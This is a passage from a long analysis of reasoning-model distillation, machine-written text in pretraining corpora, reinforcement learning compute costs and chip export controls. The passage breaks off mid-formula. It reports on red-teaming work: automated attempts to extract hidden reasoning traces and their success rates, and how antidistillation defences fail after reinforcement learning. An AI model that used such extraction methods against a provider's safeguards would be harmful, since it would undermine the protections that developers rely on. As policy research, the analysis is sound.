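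In the paper's supplement, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek states that it pretrained the base model, V3-Base, only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It also says it noticed that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", which may have passed on knowledge to V3-Base indirectly. DeepSeek denies intentionally adding text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining.

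If this is accurate, R1-Zero qualifies for grade 2 (no outside text knowingly put into pretraining) but not grade 3 (machine-written text filtered out as well). Outsiders can't check, because DeepSeek hasn't published the data. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek a zero on disclosure of how it acquired its data, partly because the company doesn't say whether it crawled the web itself or used existing datasets. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a published commentary with a similar complaint about opaque training data.

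The dates are better evidence than the denial. *DeepSeek-R1* gives July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September and hid the full traces, so V3-Base can't have learned from web pages containing o1 or R1 traces. It could have been trained on shorter step-by-step answers from GPT-4 and similar models, but those models weren't good enough at hard mathematics to have supplied most of the solutions. On the 2024 Chinese high school olympiad, which DeepSeek says came after the cutoff, R1 scored 78.8% and GPT-4o 10.8%.

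Early in training, R1-Zero almost never used the word "wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders. It used the word occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and much more often after step 8,000. A base model pretrained on many long reasoning traces would probably have used it sooner.

Chatbot text may still have helped indirectly, by improving the base model that reinforcement learning started from. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* notes that V3-Base was more accurate than GPT-4o on reasoning problems before reinforcement learning, and that other models' outputs in its web data could be part of the reason.

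Most of the early outside replications used Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024, before R1 came out, so long traces from R1 can't explain their results either. The contents of Alibaba's synthetic pretraining data are still unknown.

### Microsoft's attempt to keep machine-written text out

*MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, describes a much more determined effort to keep out text generated by language models. Microsoft used none in the 30 trillion tokens of pretraining. It drew the mid-training data from the same corpus, so it added no teacher's solutions at that stage. It also excluded Hugging Face and similar sites, where developers share datasets, including collections of reasoning traces.

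However, the corpus includes web pages up to September 2025, eight months after R1's release, and PDFs up to December 2025. Microsoft therefore had to find and remove AI-generated text, whereas DeepSeek's earlier cutoff had excluded the long traces automatically.

Microsoft's own crawl covered about 1.2 trillion web pages. The company scored pages with a proprietary AI-text detector, had people inspect the results, and removed whole domains that contained extensive AI-generated content. The data-processing appendix gives neither the detector's error rate nor the threshold for "extensive".

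This method should work well against sites that publish almost nothing but machine-written articles, but it is less suited to sites where people and chatbots both contribute. If 3% of a forum's million pages contain chatbot answers, Microsoft may well keep the whole forum, including those 30,000 pages. Reasoning traces often appear on mixed sites because people paste them into discussions and blog posts to comment on them. The filter very likely missed some of these traces.

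The gap may be larger for code, which makes up 54.6% of the pretraining mixture and includes data up to June 2025. The appendix describes rules for removing code generated by conventional tools, but no detector for code written by AI. Commits, which record programmers' changes to a project, account for 4.5 trillion of the roughly 7 trillion tokens of GitHub data. Microsoft took up to 10,000 of the most recent commits from each repository, which favours years when programmers had AI assistants.

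The appendix describes no AI-text detector for PDFs either. Microsoft selected documents for mid-training, mainly PDFs, based on technical correctness and depth of reasoning, and a good solution written by a frontier model would easily meet both criteria.

Microsoft also used two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, one to find near-duplicates and the other to judge the quality of web pages about code. Neither added text to the corpus, but using them rules out grade 4 (no outside model in any role). Microsoft has a reasonable claim to grade 3 for web pages and a weaker one for code and PDFs.

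The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. Microsoft says the model had seen no reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, but its filtering can't establish that. The result still suggests that a developer can reach a high level in competition mathematics without deliberately adding a teacher's text to pretraining, and after filtering out much of the model-written text from the web.

### How much of the web is machine-written

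Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) is one of the largest recent measurements of AI text on the web. It sampled nearly half a million pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. About 10% of the pages showed signs of AI writing or editing, as did 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release.

The detector makes some mistakes. Pew Research Center found that it flagged about 1% of pages collected before ChatGPT existed, most of which people must have written. If a detector flags a share $f$ of human pages and catches every machine-written one, a measured share $m$ implies a true share of

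$$\frac{m-f}{1-f}.$$

With $f$ at 1%, a measured 10% becomes 9.1%, so the correction is small for the web as a whole but important for university sites. The measured share was 9.35% on .com domains, 4.59% on .org, 1.03% on .edu and 0.76% on .gov. The .edu and .gov figures are about what the detector would report if people had written every page. Lecture notes and course pages, among the best sources of worked reasoning, may therefore contain very little machine-written text.

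Graphite, a marketing company, gives a higher estimate than Pew, that AI has generated roughly half of new web articles since early 2025. It used three detectors and puts their false-positive and average false-negative rates below 2%. Its earlier study used a single detector that wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), but its estimate was only 3.3 points higher. Detector errors therefore don't explain most of the difference from Pew. A more likely reason is that Graphite counted only articles and lists, which companies produce in bulk to attract search traffic. Another study, quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

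None of these figures measures the share of machine-written text in a training corpus, or the share that contains useful reasoning. Marketing articles written by a chatbot teach a model very little mathematics, and developers discard most low-quality pages. Microsoft AI, for example, removed the bottom 70% of its general English pages by estimated quality.

But a tiny share of a corpus can still be a lot of text. Epoch AI estimated that R1's whole fine-tuning set was 6.4 billion tokens. Microsoft's model was trained on 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text, so if one token in 700 were frontier-model reasoning, that would match the size of R1's set. This reasoning would probably have less effect scattered through pretraining than concentrated just before reinforcement learning, but web surveys can't show how much less.

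### What reasoning text in pretraining does

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of reasoning text directly with a controlled experiment. They pretrained several 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on a trillion tokens. One model was trained only on a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the others, question-and-answer reasoning data made up 20% of the training text.

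The researchers then fine-tuned the models on long reasoning traces written by strong teachers. They ran one pass of GRPO on two of the models, the one without reasoning data and the one with the most varied mixture. The table gives the average scores of these two models. The set of tests changed from stage to stage, so scores in different rows aren't comparable.

| Stage | No reasoning data in pretraining | Reasoning data in pretraining |
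|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.7 | 64.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 26.6 | 51.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.9 | 56.7 |

The model pretrained on reasoning data was still far ahead after reinforcement learning, scoring 45.2% on AIME 2024 against 12.3% for the model pretrained without it. Even with twice as much fine-tuning, the model pretrained without reasoning data averaged 34.0, below the 37.3 of the weakest model pretrained with it.

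The experiment also shows how a teacher's influence could go unnoticed. Adding 1.2 million carefully selected examples, with long traces by strong teachers, to a much larger reasoning dataset made no difference to the average score after pretraining. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained with these examples scored 4.3 points higher than the one pretrained without them. A developer that finds no benefit from leaked traces in its base model therefore can't conclude that they will have no effect later.

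These results are strong evidence that reasoning text in pretraining matters, but weaker evidence about web contamination. Reasoning text made up a fifth of the trillion tokens, or 200 billion, a far higher share than anyone would expect in ordinary web pages. Both models also learned from teacher traces before reinforcement learning, so neither run resembles R1-Zero. Akter and colleagues didn't test whether equally good human-written solutions would have worked as well, so the gain may come from worked reasoning regardless of who wrote it.

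Some of the gain may not come from better reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that relies heavily on knowledge, the final scores were 41.1% and 72.9%. The question-and-answer data probably also taught the model facts and how to handle exam questions.

Much smaller amounts of well-chosen text can have an effect, as Gandhi and colleagues found with Llama on Countdown. However, they trained the model on that text in concentrated form after ordinary pretraining, not scattered through a web crawl.

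A model can improve its reasoning by fine-tuning on its own output, without any chatbot text. Zelikman and colleagues showed this with STaR, a method they published in March 2022, before ChatGPT. Their gains were on arithmetic, commonsense questions and school word problems, and the reasoning was short, so STaR does not show whether a model could learn long, self-correcting reasoning from human text alone.

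### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could pretrain the same model several times on text from before November 2022, changing only the extra text added each time. The added text would always have the same number of tokens and cover the same subjects.

| Added to the old text | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| More human text from the same years | How far reinforcement learning gets without chatbot text |
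| Ordinary chatbot answers | Whether short machine-written solutions make a difference |
| Long traces by reasoning models | Whether published traces make a difference |
| Human solutions to the same problems, with all the working | Whether the benefit depends on having a teacher model |

Each version would then go through identical reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning first and tests written after the experiment began. The researchers would need to try several amounts, from one in 700 up to the 20% that Akter and colleagues used, repeat each run with different random seeds, and continue training until scores stop rising. If the model trained only on human text reaches the same level more slowly, leaked text saves computing power. If it levels off lower, the leaked text supplied something that reinforcement learning couldn't. The version with human solutions would show whether a developer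 could pay people to supply it instead.

This would be affordable. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about $4.8\times10^{22}$ operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. That is roughly 33,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, or about $70,000 at $2 an hour. Twelve pretraining runs, enough for three seeds of each version at one dose, would cost under a million dollars before reinforcement learning. That is far cheaper than the full-scale comparison CNAS had in mind, though experiments on a small model might miss some effects that matter in a large one.

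The main difficulty would be getting human solutions that include false starts. People rarely write these down, so the researchers would probably have to record experts thinking aloud and transcribe the recordings.

### What controls can still protect

Distillation controls can't withdraw text that is already public. Axios describes Common Crawl, one of the main sources of pretraining data, as an open database of over 300 billion web pages that grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. Rivals can keep their own copies of it and of the published collections of R1's traces, so they would still have whatever these contribute to mathematical reasoning after losing access to every frontier model. Controls can therefore delay rivals only in gaining abilities that frontier models have acquired more recently and that aren't yet demonstrated in public text.

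New text will continue to leak as paying customers publish it. Closing suspicious accounts does little to stop this, because most of the people posting it are legitimate users. Hiding the reasoning trace helps more, because customers can't publish a trace they never see. A rival's crawler may then collect a finished program or proof, but not the failed attempts and corrections that led to it.

A legal definition of distillation has to allow for accidental exposure. A rule against training on any frontier-model output would probably cover most developers that use recent web data, including Microsoft, even though it filters its data. Regulators could more sensibly ask whether a developer deliberately collected a teacher's outputs. Account records and data purchases can help show this.

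Contamination also limits how far the results in mathematics apply to newer abilities. By the time DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the web contained decades of human solutions and more than a year of step-by-step chatbot answers. A rival trying to rebuild an ability that appeared in frontier models last month, such as managing a software project for several days, would find far fewer examples. Public repositories record the finished changes but contain little about how the model planned the work or recovered from mistakes. The rival would need to get its first successful attempts by paying people to demonstrate the work or by starting with much shorter projects.

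## Distillation against direct reinforcement learning in smaller models

A teacher model can supply the first successful attempts at a hard task, which a developer would otherwise have to search for or pay for. Several groups have measured the savings by comparing small models trained on a teacher's outputs with small models trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts. A widely quoted result is that distillation takes a tenth of the computing power that reinforcement learning does. That figure leaves out the computing power used to make the teacher, and other comparisons found little or no advantage from distillation.

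### Bits per attempt and bits per token

A pass-or-fail verdict carries one bit at most, and much less on hard problems. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information per verdict is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A pass/fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, and 0.08 bits at 1%. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, a model with a 1% success rate generates about 125,000 tokens per bit of feedback.

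A teacher's text carries information at every token. If the student gave the teacher's next token a probability $q$, that token conveys $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is 0.07 bits at 95% and 3.3 bits at 10%. At an average of 0.2 bits per token, a 10,000-token trace carries 2,000 bits. But many of those bits concern wording and layout, so the practical advantage over reinforcement learning is far smaller than the bit count alone would indicate.

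Fine-tuning on a teacher's text also has a weakness. The student only practises continuing from the positions the teacher gets into, so it may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores each token of it. The score for token $o_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(o_t)}{p_{\text{student}}(o_t)}.$$

If the student gave a token a 30% probability and the teacher gives it 60%, the score is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 1%, the score is −3.0.

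A rival that buys a model's outputs usually gets only text, so it can't run on-policy distillation in this form. It needs a teacher it can run on its own chips, such as its own larger model or an open-weight one.

### DeepSeek's comparison and Mistral's

DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. For the other, DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning alone, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores:

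| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |

The distilled copy did better on all three tests. Hu's and Yu's groups got about the same AIME score from this base model as DeepSeek did, so DeepSeek's direct run wasn't unusually poor. DeepSeek concluded that small models need enormous computing power to learn through direct reinforcement learning and may still not catch up with distilled ones.

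The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1. DeepSeek reported that R1's post-training took about 147,000 GPU-hours, on top of pretraining a model with 671 billion parameters. The two copies probably also trained on different problems, which may explain some of the gap.

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a similar result, in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The article gives no score for the same model trained with direct reinforcement learning, so the result shows that distillation works but not how much advantage it has over that method.

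Mistral got a different result with a 24-billion-parameter model. According to its technical report, *Magistral* (2025), the model scored 65.4% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on traces from the larger Magistral Medium. It scored 65.8% with reinforcement learning alone and 70.7% with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Compared with fine-tuning alone, reinforcement learning alone did better on science questions and worse on programming, so the two methods look about equal overall.

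Each distilled model finished seven or eight points below its teacher on this exam, where R1 scored 79.8% and Magistral Medium 73.6%. The results of direct training differed much more, with DeepSeek's model reaching 47% and Mistral's smaller model nearly 66%. Zeng and colleagues had reached only 13% with a short run on a Mistral base model of that size. The starting checkpoints may have differed, but the length and quality of the training probably explain much of the gap. If a research group puts little effort into its reinforcement learning, distillation will look better than it should.

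Mistral trained Magistral Medium by reinforcement learning, without traces from an existing reasoning model. The 70.7% result therefore depended on a teacher, but that teacher was Mistral's own model rather than another developer's.

### Counting GPU-hours

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the computing time for both methods. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on outputs from larger Qwen3 models, then continued its training in two ways:

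| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores than direct reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. However, both versions of the model had already learned from a teacher, so the table doesn't show what training without one would take. The GPU-hours also exclude the training of the larger Qwen3 models.

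At $2 per GPU-hour, the 16,120 hours saved would cost about $32,000, a small amount for a company of this size. If a developer saved that many hours on every small model, the total saving would exceed the 147,000 GPU-hours used to train a teacher by the tenth model. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different companies and chips, and a developer would normally want the large model as a product anyway.

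Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran a similar comparison in *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, October 2025). Its researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 teacher-written examples, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. They estimated that reaching 70% by fine-tuning alone would have taken about 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computing power. The higher figure includes the computing power the teacher needed to write the examples. Both methods in this estimate use a teacher, so it doesn't compare distillation with direct reinforcement learning.

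Their other experiment bears more directly on how much training a teacher saves. They trained the base model by reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computing power. But they needed reinforcement learning to create the teacher, so the two runs together used more computing power than reinforcement learning alone. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power to search for good strategies, and that passing these on takes little computing power once a model has found them.

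A rival that distils an American model therefore avoids paying for the search, because the American developer has already paid for it. If the rival loses access, it can pay for the search once, using its own largest model, and distil that model into smaller ones. It would keep most of the saving on its small models, provided its largest model is good enough to teach them.

### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

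Developers often use both methods in turn, so it also matters how much of the teacher's advantage survives reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained a range of small models with each method on the same sets of questions. For most of them, the teacher was a Qwen2.5-14B model that had been trained with reinforcement learning.

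Reinforcement learning gave a higher average score than distillation on three mathematics tests in every case except Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the researchers treat as an outlier. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best, but the researchers only had enough computing power to try it on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

This seems to contradict DeepSeek's result, but the teacher here was much weaker than R1, and the students didn't get a huge collection of extra examples. Distillation also overtook reinforcement learning when each model got many attempts per problem. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* likewise found reinforcement learning better for single attempts and distillation more efficient at widening the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts.

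Javaheri and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each method penalises. Fine-tuning heavily penalises the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher writes, so the student learns to produce a wider range of solutions, including some it carries out badly. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the student's output on the solutions that work. This also explains why using both methods in that order works better than using either alone.

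A teacher's text doesn't have to be very good to help a student that is later trained with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters a teacher's outputs to make them worse training material, at three strengths on a 0.5-billion-parameter student. The two weaker settings cut the teacher's own performance by 10% and 30%, and the students did worse after fine-tuning. But after reinforcement learning, these students nearly matched one that had learned from unaltered text, and all of them did better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but it also cut the teacher's performance by 86%, which would make the service useless to customers.

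These results suggest that much of a teacher's value at the cold start comes from giving the student something workable to improve on. Gandhi's group had similarly found that traces with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones on Countdown. Javaheri and colleagues also found that, after the students went through reinforcement learning, full reasoning traces lost most of their advantage over material based on what customers can see.

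### OpenAI's test of hidden reasoning traces

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much hidden reasoning traces add to distillation in programming and cybersecurity. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline condition, the student learned from the teacher's final responses, tool interactions and reasoning summaries, all of which users normally see. In the other condition, the student also had the teacher's exact reasoning traces, so that OpenAI could find out how much additional cyber capability they would transfer.

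According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the training tasks covered programming and defensive cybersecurity. After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better than the other student. After further training, it did better only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested.

Other accounts of the same study are less precise. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning and reports that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning when the student could use more computing to answer. This phrase could refer to more than one budget. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, omits the condition but describes the reinforcement learning as "lightweight".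 If it was lightweight, a longer run might have changed the result again, in either direction.

None of the three gives scores, so the remaining advantage could be anything from a point or two to a large gap. They also omit the student's size and the budgets tested. OKDIARIO's wording supports the claim that, after reinforcement learning, the traces helped only at the highest budget, but its report is a press summary of a company's internal study, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its traces hidden.

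The pattern may arise because a student trained on exact traces learns to reason at greater length. It would then do badly under a tight limit on reasoning length and benefit more from a generous one. If so, hiding the traces would matter more for users who can afford long runs, such as a well-funded hacking group, than for a company selling cheap answers. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces could limit the transfer of offensive cyber capability. That seems reasonable for users with large budgets, but the reported result gives little support for the conclusion at smaller budgets.

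The study measures the additional value of the hidden traces. Both students learned from the teacher, so it doesn't show what a rival would lose without any of the teacher's outputs. Hidden traces are getting harder to obtain. In OpenAI's tests, automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. If those safeguards hold up outside OpenAI's tests, a rival will have to rely on visible outputs, which in this study were often at least as useful as hidden traces after reinforcement learning.

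### Using a verifier to correct the teacher

A student model can become worse at a task by imitating a better model. Suppose a student is equally likely to try solving an equation by factorising or by substitution. It succeeds 20% of the time when it factorises and 60% when it substitutes, so its overall success rate is 40%. The teacher is good at factorising and chooses it 90% of the time. If the student learns to factorise as often as the teacher but gets no better at either method, its success rate falls to $0.9\times20\%+0.1\times60\%=24\%$.

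Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* that a small step towards the teacher's preferences lowers the student's expected reward whenever the teacher tends to prefer choices that the student is worse at completing. A verifier can help detect this because it shows how the student's own attempts turned out.

In *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) discarded any teacher score that would make a token less likely when the student's attempt was correct, or more likely when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues gave such scores less weight instead of discarding them, because even a failed attempt can contain good steps.

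*Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (Shi, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) takes a group of attempts at the same problem and calculates the correlation between the verifier's results and how strongly the teacher favours each attempt. If the two agree, the student moves further towards the teacher's preferences, possibly past them. If they disagree strongly enough, the student can move the other way. According to the paper, simply adding GRPO's reward to on-policy distillation brings only marginal gains because the verifier's signal is so sparse by comparison.

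All three groups report better results than with plain on-policy distillation. Xu and colleagues report average gains of 3.5 points in mathematics for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 2.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter one, with 1.6 points in programming. Plain on-policy distillation also uses a teacher, so these gains don't show how much a developer saves compared with direct reinforcement learning. However, Shi and colleagues say that reinforcement learning from the verifier alone needs far more steps to reach comparable accuracy.

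Like plain on-policy distillation, these methods suit a company distilling its own models better than a rival buying answers. As formulated, they also need the teacher and student to split text into tokens the same way. In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the same 17,000 problems later used to train the students.

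### When the student is nearly as good as the teacher

A rival's flagship model may be only slightly behind the model it learns from, unlike most of the students in these experiments, so the tenfold saving in Alibaba's comparison probably doesn't apply to it.

As a student's token probabilities approach its teacher's, the scores in on-policy distillation approach zero, and the student has less to learn from them. A verifier can still separate good attempts from bad ones as long as the student sometimes fails. Lin and colleagues say that plain on-policy distillation limits a student to its teacher's level. DeepSeek's and Mistral's fine-tuned students finished below their teachers. If a rival's model already scored 76% after reinforcement learning, and a teacher scoring 80% could bring a student only to 73%, imitation alone would make the model worse. However, a student as large as its teacher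 might finish closer to the teacher's score.

Two models with similar average scores can fail on different problems. If the rival's model already solves a problem half the time, a teacher's solution replaces only about two attempts, but if the model solves it once in 10,000 attempts, the solution can replace about 10,000. A rival close to the frontier would therefore benefit from a teacher on fewer problems, but could still save many attempts on each.

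The experiments with students and teachers of the same size don't settle how many months of a flagship model's development a teacher could save. Xu and colleagues, and Thinking Machines Lab in its second experiment, started with a base model and used a teacher that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the two models were far apart in ability. A better test would start with a large model that has already gained most of what it can from its own reinforcement learning, then compare more of that training with distillation from a slightly stronger outside model. It would count the compute used in each case and report results separately for problems that the student almost never solves.

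## The compute bill and chip export controls

A developer that loses access to its teacher model has to find successful attempts by running its own model, which takes chips. Reaching the reasoning level of early 2025 didn't take many. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and training R1 took a further 80 hours. Preparing fine-tuning data took about 5,000 more GPU-hours, bringing R1's post-training total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $295,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The base model cost far more. DeepSeek-V3's technical report, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), gives 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for the full training, or about $5.6 million at the same price.

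A serious developer can afford these sums, but chip controls can still hurt it if it can't get enough good chips at any price. The number and kind of chips therefore matter more than their cost.

### Where the GPU-hours go

The developer pays for generating attempts, updating the model's weights, checking results, and runs that fail or serve only as experiments. DeepSeek's settings for R1-Zero allow a rough estimate of the first two costs.

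Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, which makes 5.3 million attempts. If they averaged 8,000 tokens, the total was about 43 billion tokens. The average is assumed, but R1-Zero's attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands during training, and the correct traces that DeepSeek later collected for R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in programming.

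The model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rules of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and updating the model on it takes six. Computing the penalty for drifting from the reference copy takes two more, because the copy has to process the same text. This estimate also assumes that the chips do everything except generation at 40% of their peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations a second.

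| Part of the run | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts | $3.2\times10^{21}$ | about 92,000 |
| Running the reference copy | $3.2\times10^{21}$ | about 2,200 |
| Updating the weights | $9.5\times10^{21}$ | about 6,600 |
| Total | $1.6\times10^{22}$ | about 101,000 |

The hours for generation are DeepSeek's published total minus the other two rows, so they include checking answers and idle time. On these assumptions, generation uses a fifth of the operations but about nine-tenths of the hours. If the attempts were half or twice as long as assumed, generation would still take between 83% and 96% of the hours.

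Generation uses chips inefficiently because the model produces one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory but does only a little arithmetic with them. During a training update, the whole text already exists, so the chip can process all the tokens at once.

Idle chips probably account for many of the hours too. In each round, DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts and used them to make 16 updates. The run had 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. At 30 tokens a second, an attempt that reaches the 32,768-token limit also takes about 18 minutes. Many chips may have been mostly idle at the end of each round while a few long attempts finished.

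Newer software avoids much of this. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, 2025) kept some chips generating continuously while others updated the weights. They reached about the same final performance as a method that works in rounds, with less computing power, but still used 64 of their 80 chips for generation. If each chip could generate 1,000 tokens a second, R1-Zero's 43 billion tokens would take about 12,000 GPU-hours.

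Checking a mathematical answer costs almost nothing, but running software tests can get expensive. If testing each of R1-Zero's attempts had taken a minute on two ordinary processor cores, at 4 cents per core-hour, the tests would have cost about $7,000. If each test had taken an hour, they would have cost $425,000, about twice as much as the GPUs. But ordinary processors are much easier to buy than AI chips, so the bigger problem for a rival under chip controls is that its AI chips sit idle until the tests finish.

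Tool use also makes each attempt slower. *SearchSkill* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search engine. The initial fine-tuning took 1.2 hours on four chips. Reinforcement learning used most of the compute because the model searched repeatedly during every attempt.

### From one run to a research programme

Published training costs cover a wide range:

| Training | Model size (parameters) | Chip-hours |
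|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 3,800 (A100) |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 comparison | 8 billion | 17,920 |
| Largest run by Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion | 100,000 (GB200) |
| R1-Zero | 671 billion | 101,000 (H800) |
| DeepSeek-V3, full training | 671 billion | 2,788,000 (H800) |

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts DeepScaleR's cost at about $4,500, but that project started from a model already trained on R1's traces. A GB200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H800, so Khatri and colleagues used more compute on a small model than DeepSeek used on R1-Zero.

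They wanted to know how much each extra hour buys. They fitted a curve to the model's pass rate $R_C$ after training with computing power $C$:

$$R_C-R_0=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing power that brings half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the fit gave a ceiling of 64.5% and a $B$ of 1.70. With that value of $B$, the returns look like this:

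| Computing power, as a multiple of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 8 | 97% |

A rival that can do only half as much training as the leader loses little if both are already near the performance ceiling. It loses more if the shortage forces it to use a smaller model or shorter attempts, because these lower the ceiling. In the study, a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

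The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000, so a developer can abandon a poor training recipe early. But the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the models had already been fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The curve therefore doesn't show how much compute it takes to get a model started without a teacher, or to teach it a new kind of task.

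The final run also accounts for only part of the compute. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, four times as many as in their largest run. Their first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and they tested many changes one by one. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, for example, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU-hours cover the runs that produced R1-Zero and R1 and the fine-tuning data, but not failed attempts. If its whole programme also took four times as much, it used about 590,000 GPU-hours, or $1.2 million. A rival today would need less trial and error because it can read the published results.

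Reinforcement learning compute has grown relative to pretraining. Khatri and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Khatri and colleagues also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. A tenfold increase in R1-Zero's share would bring it to 37.5% of pretraining compute. These figures are from 2025, and no leading American developer seems to have published the share for a 2026 model.

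Microsoft AI pretrained a larger base model, MAI-Base-1, on 8,000 GB200 chips. The model has 35 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens, including mid-training, which comes to $7\times10^{24}$ operations by the usual rule. That is about 2 million GPU-hours at 40% of peak speed, or ten days on 8,000 chips, though the real run was probably slower. Reinforcement learning at 37.5% of that compute would take 750,000 GPU-hours, or four days on 8,000 chips but three and a half months on 300.

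### Using weaker chips to generate attempts

Generation depends heavily on how fast a chip reads its memory, so a chip with slow arithmetic can still do it well. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under earlier export limits. It does about 148 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for an H100, but it reads memory faster, at 4.0 trillion bytes a second compared with 3.35 trillion.

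Suppose a chip holds a model with $P$ parameters, each stored in two bytes and all used for every token. If the chip works on $b$ attempts at once, the time to add one token to each is roughly

$$\max\left(\frac{2P}{M},\ \frac{2Pb}{F}\right),$$

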